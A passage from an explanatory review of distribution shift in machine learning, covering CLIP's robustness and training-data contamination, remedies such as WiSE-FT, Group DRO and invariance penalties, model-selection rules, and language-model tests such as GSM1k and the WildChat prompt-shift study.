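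The wording of captions at test time had little effect on robustness. In more than a hundred experiments, some with random words around the category name, certain wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Guessing at random on a quarter of all images produces the same apparent advantage. On the ImageNetV2 line from Recht and colleagues, a standard model with 80% accuracy on the original test scores 68.6% on the new images. If it guesses on a quarter of the images in each test, its scores fall to about 60% and 51.5%. The line predicts only 46.4% for a model with 60% accuracy, so effective robustness rises by about 5 points even though the model is worse on both tests.

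Contrastive losses didn't improve robustness either when the training images came from ImageNet alone, which left the choice of training images as the remaining explanation. Captions matter indirectly, because they let a developer use a huge and varied collection of images without paying anyone to label it.

The experiments were careful, but their models were weak. The best model trained only on the recovered ImageNet captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes the low accuracy of such experiments and calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. Fang and colleagues credit the diversity of the training images, but YFCC also differs from ImageNet in many other ways. The test sets may simply look more like YFCC than like ImageNet, which would fit the later finding by Shi and colleagues that CLIP's advantage depends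 on which dataset supplies the standard test.

### Were the "shifted" images already on the web?

Sketches are rare in ImageNet, so they are a shift for a model trained on it, but they are common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for near copies of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M had near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set had near copies of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in LAION-400M and up to 69% of those with a near copy.

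This correlation could have another cause, since common subjects may be both easier and more often copied. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP without the suspect images. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than that one. To save computing time, they started from a version of LAION with half the images and most of the repetition removed. They also added ImageNet's training pictures.

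| Training images | Deleted | ImageNet | Sketches | Paintings, sculptures etc. | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Without close relatives of the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Without close relatives of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points, and training images that closely resemble the test images explain only about 5 of them.

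But deleting images that closely resemble a dog sketch leaves many sketches of cats and chairs, from which a model can learn how drawings work. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on these labels to sort the remaining images. By a strict count, at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 deletions, or about 12 million, were renditions.

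CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when trained on the 57 million images that a classifier confidently labeled natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalizing to new styles. Their test may understate the drop, because they set the classifier to be right 98% of the time, so around a million of the images may not have been natural.

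The two studies are compatible. CLIP doesn't need to have seen a near copy of a test sketch, but it does benefit from having seen sketches. Still, "illusion" seems too strong as a general verdict. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet consist of ordinary photographs, so CLIP's smaller drops there can't come from having seen the right style. On ObjectNet, deleting training images that closely resembled the test images made hardly any difference. The contamination argument is strong for sketches and paintings but much weaker for changes of camera angle.

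### LAION-C

If the web contains almost every realistic kind of image, a fair test of unfamiliar input may have to be artificial. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that older tests with added blur or noise are no longer new to models trained on web images. They designed six stranger distortions, including rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, covering it with picture stickers, and breaking it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion has five strengths, and the task is to choose among 16 broad categories such as bird, boat and chair.

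Researchers tested 58 models on images with new kinds of distortion, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. Many models that scored almost alike on older distortions differed widely on the new ones. A large CLIP-based model that correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted images scored 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on images with stickers. Training on the exact distortions raised the scores to 80.6% and 67.4%, so many of the distorted images could still be recognized.

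Nineteen students also took the test in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and 2 seconds to answer. The best models matched the best students on mosaics, vertical lines and digital glitches and beat them on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues call this reassuring. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it uses the best of 58 models for each distortion and strength, whereas a user has to choose one model in advance.

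LAION-C is also a synthetic shift. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to blur and noise was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and models in practical use are unlikely to encounter images like LAION-C's mosaics. The result is decent evidence that recent vision models do more than recall familiar kinds of image, but weak evidence of how well they would perform on images from a new hospital.

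### Fine-tuning and averaging the weights

A developer with a particular task usually continues the training of a model like CLIP on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list results for one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models before and after training a new last layer on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
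|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures etc.) | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3% | 71.8% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, its near copy, but lowered it on all four of the more distant test sets. More aggressive fine-tuning raised accuracy further on the target data but could lower it much more elsewhere. Small changes in settings also had a large effect on accuracy on the shifted sets, and the best settings for those sets could not be identified from accuracy on the target data.

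WiSE-FT, the remedy that Wortsman and colleagues propose, takes the model's weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and averages them number by number:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The recommended value is α = 0.5 if nothing is known about the shift.

If only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each category. Suppose that for a sketch of a lemon, the original model gives "lemon" a score of 3 and "ball" 1, while the fine-tuned model gives them 1 and 2. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so the combined model is right. For an unusual photograph of a lemon, the fine-tuned model might give "lemon" 4 and "lime" 1, while the original gives them 1.5 and 2. The averages are 2.75 and 1.5, so the combined model is right again. This works as long as the model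 that is wrong tends to favor its answer by a smaller margin than the model that is right.

It is less obvious why averaging works when fine-tuning has changed every layer. Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks usually produces a network that does no better than an untrained one. Here θ₁ started from θ₀, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high along the entire straight line between them, but they do not fully explain why.

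Applied to a CLIP model with every layer fine-tuned, WiSE-FT raised accuracy under the ImageNet shifts by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and by 1 to 9 points over the zero-shot model, without losing accuracy on ImageNet. On six other shifts, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images from new years and regions, 6.2 points on animals at new cameras, about 2 points on each of two rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, and 9.0 and 23.2 points on two video tests. Accuracy on the original data never fell by more than 0.3 points.

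Averaging recovers accuracy lost during fine-tuning, so it helps less when the original model was poor at the task. The researchers chose 0.5 after seeing it work well on many shifts. That makes it a reasonable choice, but it may not work well on a new shift. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) later applied averaging to language models to keep their solutions to maths problems varied while preserving accuracy.

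### Training for the worst group

The other remedies leave the data alone and change what training tries to achieve. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, which Sagawa and others proposed in 2020, aims at subpopulation shift. It looks for the weights θ that solve

minimize over θ the maximum over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g and q is any mix of the groups, with shares that add up to 1. As with the error ceiling in the theory section, this amounts to minimizing the worst group's loss.

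A simpler remedy, reweighting, gives each group a fixed importance weight. With a 90/10 split, weights of 0.56 and 5 make the two groups count equally. Here is how ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO would judge three possible models:

| Loss on majority | Loss on minority | Ordinary average | Reweighted average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | **0.28** | 0.60 | 1.00 |
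| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.285 | **0.425** | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 | **0.50** |

Each objective prefers a different model. Group DRO accepts twice the majority's original loss in order to halve the minority's.

In practice, an algorithm adjusts q during training. After each step, it multiplies each q_g by exp(η · L_g), where η sets how fast the shares change, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose q starts at 50% for each group, η is 1, and the losses are those in the top row. Multiplying gives 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 for the majority and 0.5 × e^1 = 1.36 for the minority, which rescale to 31% and 69%. The next model update therefore counts the minority's loss more than twice as heavily as the majority's. If the losses stay the same, the next step changes the shares to 17% and 83%.

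Giving a group extra weight can't help if its loss is high because its labels are unreliable, as Koh and colleagues suspected for the New York police stops. A large network may also memorize all its training examples, which brings both losses near zero and leaves nothing to rebalance. The method protects only against new mixtures of the same groups, so a gain for the worst group at Hospital A may not carry over to Hospital B.

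Someone also has to know which group each example belongs to. Kim and colleagues describe ways to avoid needing this information. One is to train an ordinary model first and then give more weight to the examples it got wrong. Another is to cluster each class's examples by their embeddings and treat the clusters as groups.

### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Invariance penalties are meant for shortcuts. They need training data from several places, and they penalize a model for relying on a relation that varies between those places. A simple version, VREx, adds the variance of the losses to their average:

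mean of L over places + λ · variance of L over places

Suppose the type of scanner matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients at one training hospital and 75% at another, while a shadow on the lung matches it for 80% at both. With error rate as the loss, the scanner rule has a mean loss of 15% and a variance of 0.01, and the shadow rule has a mean loss of 20% and a variance of zero. Ordinary training picks the scanner rule because its mean loss is lower, but when λ is above 5, the shadow rule has the lower penalized total. If both training hospitals had used their scanners in the same way, the scanner rule would have no variance to penalize, and training with the penalty would still pick it.

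Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a better-known related method, tries to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment.

Such penalties are difficult to tune and may improve robustness only slightly. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) tested them on handwritten digits with increasing levels of noise. At a moderate level, ordinary training scored 69.6%, IRM 63.1% and VREx 61.5%. At the highest level, all three scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. The penalties were designed for shifts that involve a particular shortcut, and added noise is a synthetic shift without one. But developers seldom know in advance which kind of shift a model will face.

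### Adapting at the new place

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model after training, using unlabelled data from the new place. Yang and colleagues list one version, test-time training, among the ways to adapt large models. A simple variant uses the new data to recompute the averages with which a network standardizes its internal features. If B's scanner makes every X-ray a little brighter, subtracting B's average brightness instead of A's removes the difference. Other variants adjust the weights to make the model more confident about the new images.

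Label shift can make the correction introduce errors. Suppose an internal feature averages 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones. At A, where 20% of patients are sick, the overall average is 0.2, so healthy patients average −0.2 after subtraction. At B, where 5% are sick, the overall average is 0.05, so healthy patients average −0.05. This puts them closer to the threshold than healthy patients at A, so B gets more false alarms even though the scanners are the same. Making a model more confident may also make it more confident in its mistakes.

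### The rule that picks the final model

A trial of training methods has a hidden step. Each method has settings, such as the strength λ of a penalty, and the researcher trains many versions and reports one. Here are some invented results for ordinary training and a new method:

| | Held-out patients from A | Patients from B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first setting | 92% | 66% |
| Ordinary training, second setting | 90% | 70% |
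| New method, weak penalty | 91% | 65% |
| New method, strong penalty | 84% | 76% |

Two researchers with the same trained models can disagree about which training method is better if they use different rules to select a version from each method. One who selects the version that does best at A reports 66% for ordinary training and 65% for the new method. One who selects the version that does best at B reports 70% for ordinary training and 76% for the new method.

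Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, their benchmark for comparing such methods, around this problem. They reported every method under three rules, which *SAND-mask* (2021) also explains. One rule sets aside part of the data from every training place (20% in that account) and keeps the version that does best on it. Another leaves out one training place at a time and judges the versions there. The "oracle" rule uses labelled data from the test place itself. For ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found these average accuracies on seven datasets:

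| Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training places | 67.0% |
| Each training place left out in turn | 63.8% |
| Data from the test place (oracle) | 68.9% |

Accuracy varies by 5.1 points even when the method stays the same. About two thirds of that range comes from a single dataset of handwritten digits in which colour is a shortcut, where accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 58.5%. The choice of rule therefore matters most where there is a shortcut to avoid, which is also where these methods are supposed to help.

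In DomainBed, ordinary training matched or beat its rivals, and it also did better than earlier papers had reported for any of them. This suggests that some of the published gains came from comparing a carefully tuned new method with a baseline that had been tuned less carefully. The oracle rule is a poor guide for a hospital, because if hospital B has enough labelled patients to choose between dozens of models, it can also use their data for training.

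Leaving out one place at a time comes closest to B's situation, but each trial model then learns from fewer places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a proposed method should include a rule for choosing the final model. An invariance penalty without such a rule is incomplete, because accuracy at the training places will usually favour setting the penalty close to zero.

### Twenty-six methods and combined shifts

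Most of these trials use one kind of shift at a time. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They used five datasets of pictures labelled with several properties. In one set of celebrity portraits, for example, the labels include gender, hair colour, hairstyle and smile. By choosing which pictures to include, they could create a shortcut (nearly all the women have black hair), an imbalance (few people smile), a gap (no one in the training data has straight hair) or any combination of these. This gave 33 pairs of training and test data per dataset, or 165 in all, and three WILDS datasets brought the total to 168. They tested 26 algorithms on these pairs and analysed more than 100,000 models.

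Combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, except when one of them was a shortcut. A shortcut alone did more damage than an imbalance and a gap together, and adding either of those to a shortcut made almost no further difference. Presumably a model that already relies entirely on a shortcut such as hair colour has little performance left to lose. Methods that helped against one kind of shift also tended to help against the others, regardless of which kind they were designed for.

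The researchers conclude that simple augmentation did best overall. This means training on altered copies of the pictures, for example with random crops or changes of colour, without any theory of which shift to expect. Their averages support this only in part. All methods here use the same small network, ResNet-18, except in the last row:

| Method | Constructed shifts, from scratch | Constructed shifts, pretrained | WILDS, from scratch | WILDS, pretrained |
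|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation (average of four kinds) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| ADA (adds adversarial noise in training) | 63.0% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| Ordinary training of a vision transformer | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |

Augmentation clearly helped on the constructed shifts. On the three WILDS datasets (animals at new cameras, satellite images and Camelyon17), all four kinds of augmentation scored below ordinary training when the network was trained from scratch, though the margins of uncertainty are wide enough that this may be chance. When the network was pretrained on ImageNet, augmentation added almost 7 points. A plain vision transformer, a larger network of a different design, did even better without any special method.

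Group DRO and IRM also performed worse than ordinary training when models were trained from scratch on WILDS. This agrees with Koh and colleagues, who found, in Jeon and colleagues' summary, that existing methods were poorly equipped for real-world shifts. The test isn't quite fair to Group DRO, which is designed for new mixtures of the training groups, not for new cameras and hospitals. Jeon and colleagues did not test test-time adaptation because they included only methods that use no information about the new data.

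### Which remedies hold up on pretrained models

Pretraining has by far the best record. In the study by Jeon and colleagues, it raised the average of every trained method on both constructed shifts and WILDS. Ordinary training of the small network gained 19 points on the constructed shifts with pretraining. But the benefit depends on what the pretraining data contain. Seven pretrained models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, classified the pictures without training on the task and averaged 82.3% on the constructed shifts but only 32.2% on WILDS. On Camelyon17's tissue slides, CLIP scored 50%, the same as guessing, and GPT-4o scored 58%. On the camera-trap animals, GPT-4o scored 52% and the larger CLIP model scored 14%.

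Some of these scores changed greatly with the wording of the question, and one model went from 49% to 86% on simple shapes. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well newer models perform on tissue slides.

Augmentation takes little compute and is usually worth adding to a pretrained model. The evidence for weight averaging covers eleven natural shifts, but the people who proposed the method ran the tests. The evidence does not support invariance penalties as a general remedy. IRM did worse than ordinary training in all four columns of the table, and DomainBed also found no advantage for such methods. They might still help against a strong shortcut that varies between training environments, if there were a way to set the penalty without labels from the new environment.

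Group DRO works better on the problem it was made for. Kim and colleagues used this objective to adjust TabPFN in their 2026 simulation, and they also tested the adjustment on real data. On five tabular benchmarks, the adjusted model had substantially higher average worst-group accuracy than the unadjusted model and other robust methods that work without group labels, while its average accuracy across groups stayed competitive. The adjustment also improved four other pretrained models for tables.

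In the simulation, the adjustment reduced the share of attention that a typical majority row gives to its own group from 97% to 64%. The model therefore uses less of the most relevant evidence for most people to serve the rest. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely the mix of groups is to change, which can't be determined from the training data.

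## Experiments on language models

Researchers could search a public collection of web images for near copies of the images they used to test CLIP. Large language models also learn from much of the web, but their developers usually keep the training data secret, so it is hard to tell whether a given text is out-of-distribution for them.

Zhao describes such training data as a mixture:

P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M

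Each P_j is one source of text, such as news, computer code or medical notes, and α_j is its share. If discharge letters like Hospital B's make up one part in a million, they are technically in-distribution, but the model may have learned very little from them. Someone who doesn't know the shares can't tell whether a model has seen ten such letters or a million. Zhao warns that a model can look robust only because the benchmark resembles its training data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) simply assumes that its test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it examines. If that assumption is wrong, a good score reflects the model's familiarity with the material rather than how well it handles shift.

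Most experiments therefore test the narrower question of whether a model does worse on newly written versions of a public test, on tasks published after its training data cutoff, or on requests from people unlike those whose requests it was trained on.

### BOSS: when the training set was known

Distribution shift was easier to study when most language models were fine-tuned for one task on a known dataset. One benchmark from that period, BOSS, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, covers five tasks, including judging whether a review is positive and detecting toxic comments. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large in-distribution dataset (Amazon reviews, for example) and three shifted ones.

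According to *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), Yuan and colleagues chose BOSS's shifted datasets for reviews and toxic comments by looking for ones whose average text embedding was far from that of the original dataset. This measures the shift, but averages can mislead, since a mix of furious and delighted reviews could have the same average as a set of lukewarm ones. One of the toxicity datasets is also an adversarial version of an existing dataset, so BOSS doesn't measure natural shift alone.

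*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) summarizes results showing that models that did better on the original data also tended to do better on the shifted data, a trend similar to the one for image classifiers. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuned specialist models outperformed large models given a few examples in the prompt when training data were plentiful, but did worse when data were scarce. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of its answers, did not help. Simple augmentation, such as swapping words or replacing them with synonyms, often made large language models worse, whereas cropping and recolouring had helped with images.

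The examples in a prompt can also come from a different source than the test questions. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) took the examples from one collection of film reviews and the test questions from another, and used labels unrelated in meaning to the sentiment. Small OpenAI models of the time lost up to 36% in accuracy. A larger one, text-curie-001, lost 4%, and the largest showed no significant change. Each score is based on only 100 test reviews, so chance could explain the 4% loss but not the 36% loss.

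### GSM1k: the same test, written again

GSM8k is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released publicly in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models solved more than 95% of them. This could be because the models had learned arithmetic or because their training data included the test problems.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a data company, created GSM1k, a new version of the GSM8k test, much as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes how they did it, using only human writers. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and invented a new one with the same number of steps. Other workers solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check, and the team kept 1,205 whose answers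 were about as large as GSM8k's.

The team then checked that GSM1k matched GSM8k. People shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k existed scored about the same on both sets, though this is weak evidence because both models were poor at arithmetic.

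The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop.

A simple calculation helps to interpret this. Suppose a model can really solve a share a of such problems, and has also memorized the answers to a share m of the old ones, regardless of difficulty. Its scores are then

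old test: m + (1 − m) · a

new test: a

and the drop is m · (1 − a). With a = 60% and m = 20%, the drop is 8 points. A model with a = 95% that has memorized just as many answers drops by only 1 point, which is too small to detect reliably with 1,205 problems. The small drops among leading models are therefore good evidence that they can do school arithmetic, but poor evidence that they had never seen the test.

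Zhang and colleagues suspect that Mistral Large saw GSM8k in training, even though its accuracy did not drop on the new problems. It was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they doubt that the company removed GSM8k from the training data of that model alone. They also think that the overfitted models had learned more than answers, since Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6 points but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

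They also looked for memorization directly, by measuring how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test:

(1/c) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters and xᵢ is the i-th token, a word or piece of a word. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and there were clear exceptions. Llemma's public training data included a few GSM8k problems, yet it showed hardly any drop. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, did not assign the test an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the solutions leaked through this second model. Other developers may have collected training problems that resemble GSM8k, or kept whichever version of their model scored best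 on it. Selecting a version this way can inflate a score even if no test question leaked, and is the same problem that DomainBed exposed in image models.

GSM1k measures this inflation because the new problems come from nearly the same distribution as the old ones, so it is hardly a test of distribution shift. A model whose score doesn't drop on GSM1k could still fail on dosage calculations written in a nurse's shorthand. The results are also for 2024 models, and the test can't easily be reused on newer ones, which may have trained on the problems because Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing them by June 2025 at the latest.

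*ThinkBench* (2025) reworks existing test items instead of writing new ones. All the models it tested did worse on the reworked items, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. *ThinkBench* attributes the drop to the models' earlier exposure to the originals. That is plausible, but reworking an item can also make it harder. This kind of editing is also closer to a synthetic shift than to a natural one.

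### Tasks published after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorized a task that did not exist when its developer collected the training data. Researchers can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date when those data end. An early comparison found what *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls a "cliff like decline" in GPT-4's results on medium and hard competition problems published after its cutoff.

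Tasks from after the cutoff may also be harder, and the facts may be different. Yang and colleagues use the example of a model trained before 2023 that gives Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's club, although he has since moved to Inter Miami. This is concept shift, because the right answer to the same question has changed.

A second model with a later cutoff can help to separate these causes. Here are some invented scores:

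| | Tasks from 2024 | Tasks from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with data to the end of 2024 | 80% | 60% |
| Model with data to the end of 2025 | 84% | 79% |

Both years are before the newer model's cutoff, so its 5-point drop suggests that the 2025 tasks are harder. If they are harder by the same amount for the older model, that model's other 15 points of decline come from the 2025 tasks being later than its cutoff. If the tasks are mathematics problems, whose answers don't change, the likely reason is that the older model hadn't memorized the later ones. If they are questions about football clubs, the older model may have lost all 15 points because the facts changed after its cutoff.

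*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports results on 208 questions about the outcomes of events. Every model with enough questions from before its training cutoff was more accurate on those than on later ones. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 26 for Claude Sonnet. A model's accuracy on past events is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on future ones. Memorization of GSM8k creates a similar problem, although reading news about an election is not the same as memorizing a test item.

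The individual figures are rough. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 55.6% on 27 earlier questions and 39.8% on 181 later ones, a difference of 16 points with a margin of error of about 20. When *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* ranked the models on only the 94 clean questions, Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of these changes in rank would happen with any 94 questions, since a score on so few can be off by ten points.

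*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) used a set of tax-law problems to look for contamination, meaning test material in the training data, and found more signs of it in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4 than in several earlier models. On questions about whether a conclusion follows from the law, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.85% with a contamination measure of about 90%, and GPT-4.1 scored 85.66% with about 30%. Gemini 3 Pro is also the stronger model, so the comparison can't show how much contamination contributed to its higher score. When the models worked through Prolog, a programming language for logic, contamination and accuracy were weakly related.

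*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that a recent date doesn't guarantee that a test item is new. A puzzle posted yesterday may be an old one in new words. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) calls this semantic-level contamination, in which the training data contain an item with the same meaning as the test item but not an exact copy. Filters that search for matching strings of words would miss it.

### What users ask: the WildChat experiment

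Test questions are a small part of what people type into a chatbot. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied how real requests change and how this affects models trained on earlier ones. Seegmiller and Preum defined the shift relative to the fine-tuning data, which they chose themselves, to avoid the problem of undisclosed web data.

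Their source was WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for sharing their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 different opening prompts in English, with the OpenAI models' first answers, and divided them in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal parts that they call months. A model learns from the months up to some point and faces prompts from a later one. This gives 64 settings.
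- By user group, according to how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data, which gives 56 settings.
- By region, with nine places such as California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. This gives 72 settings.

The experiments cover 192 settings with 27 different training sets. Fine-tuning three base models on each set (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters) produced 81 models. The abstract's figure of 4.68 million training prompts apparently counts a training set again for every setting that uses it. The 81 models' training sets add up to about 675,000 prompts.

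For each setting, a fine-tuned model and an "oracle" answered the same 100 prompts from the new month, group or region. The oracle was the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the new source. GPT-4o then judged which answer was better or declared a tie. This comparison is close to the one Koh and colleagues recommended for WILDS.

### How MAUVE measures a shift in text

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how much the new prompts differed from the training prompts, mainly with a score called MAUVE. MAUVE first converts every prompt into an embedding and groups similar embeddings into bins. P lists the share of training prompts in each bin, and Q lists the share of new prompts in each bin.

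MAUVE compares both lists with blends of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical lists and grows as they differ:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(bin) · ln[P(bin)/R(bin)]

Each blend gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R)), where c is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the curve, which is 1 for identical collections and close to 0 for collections with nothing in common.

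Suppose there are only two bins, stories and computer code. The old prompts are 80% stories and the new ones 20%. An equal blend of the two collections is half stories, and each collection's divergence from the blend is 0.19. With the usual c = 5, both coordinates are 0.38. Both would be 1 if the collections were identical and 0.03 if one contained only stories and the other only code. Unlike the average embedding in BOSS, this method can detect that two collections differ even when their averages agree.

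The results, averaged over the three base models, were:

| New prompts from | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Another region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| The same source (random samples) | 0.96 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The prompts clearly change, since random samples from WildChat score 0.96 against each other but later months score 0.54. Later prompts tended to be longer and include more formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that English dialects explain part of the difference between regions. The use of other languages may also explain some of it, since one of their examples from Paris is in French.

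### What "73% average loss" means

The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of comparisons that the fine-tuned models lost, not a fall in accuracy. This rate measures how often an answer was worse, but not by how much. If the oracle's answers were slightly better every time, the other model would lose 100% of comparisons, though users might barely notice the difference.

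The 44% loss rate for later months should also be compared with 42%, not zero, because two equally good models that tie 16% of the time would each lose 42% of comparisons. The older models were therefore at a small disadvantage. Leaving out ties, they lost about 54% of comparisons across time, but 98% or more across user groups and regions.

The size of the shift doesn't explain this contrast. User groups differed less than months did, as measured by MAUVE, yet the loss rate across groups was about twice as high. Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for months, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's.

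The experiment's design is one reason the oracle won less often across time. For user groups and regions, the oracle is trained only on data from the new source, and the comparison model is trained on none of it. Across time, the oracle is trained on every month up to and including the new one. For example, when a model trained on months 0 to 3 is tested on month 7, its oracle is trained on 10,000 prompts from months 0 to 7. About half of these come from the same months as the comparison model's data, and only about 1,250 come from month 7. An oracle trained only on month 7 might have won far more often, so the results don't show that time matters less than who the users are.

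According to the appendix, all models made one pass through their data with the same settings, and the two models in each comparison had equally large training sets (5,000 prompts for regions and 10,000 otherwise). The oracles therefore do not appear to have had more data or a different training recipe. However, the appendix lists 774 hours of computing for training, at about two hours per run. That would be about 387 runs, not 81, so it is unclear how many separate oracles there were.

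Near-duplicate prompts may have helped the oracles. Seegmiller and Preum kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts, but they don't describe separating the users. Someone who sent the same template hundreds of times with a different message each time could therefore appear in both sets. The oracle would then have trained on almost the same request, which would help it with returning users but show little about how well it handles new users in the same group. This effect should be largest for heavy users, yet the loss rate hardly varied across pairs of user groups. Its standard deviation across those pairs was 2 to 4 points for each base model, about what chance would produce with 100 prompts per setting.

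The 87% loss rate is so high and so uniform that it needs a control. Seegmiller and Preum use random samples as a control for MAUVE but report none for the judged comparisons. They could train two models on separate samples from one user group and have GPT-4o compare them on new prompts from that group. If each model lost about 45% of the time, the 87% would be much more convincing. If one still lost most of the time, something in the procedure would be at fault. That fault is unlikely to be a bias toward whichever answer comes first, because GPT-4o split the comparisons across time fairly evenly.

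### What carries over to large general-purpose models

The change in the prompts carries over best to large chatbots, because people sent those prompts to OpenAI's general-purpose models. The loss rates come from much smaller models that learned to follow instructions from at most 10,000 prompts, often from a single region or type of user. A company that fine-tunes a small model on its first customers' prompts is in a similar position. The developer of a large chatbot can train on prompts from all these groups at once, which Seegmiller and Preum did not test.

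The results also do not rule out an effect of scale. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the smaller ones, but it was always compared with an oracle of its own size. It could have given far better answers than the 7-billion-parameter model on every prompt and still had the same loss rate.

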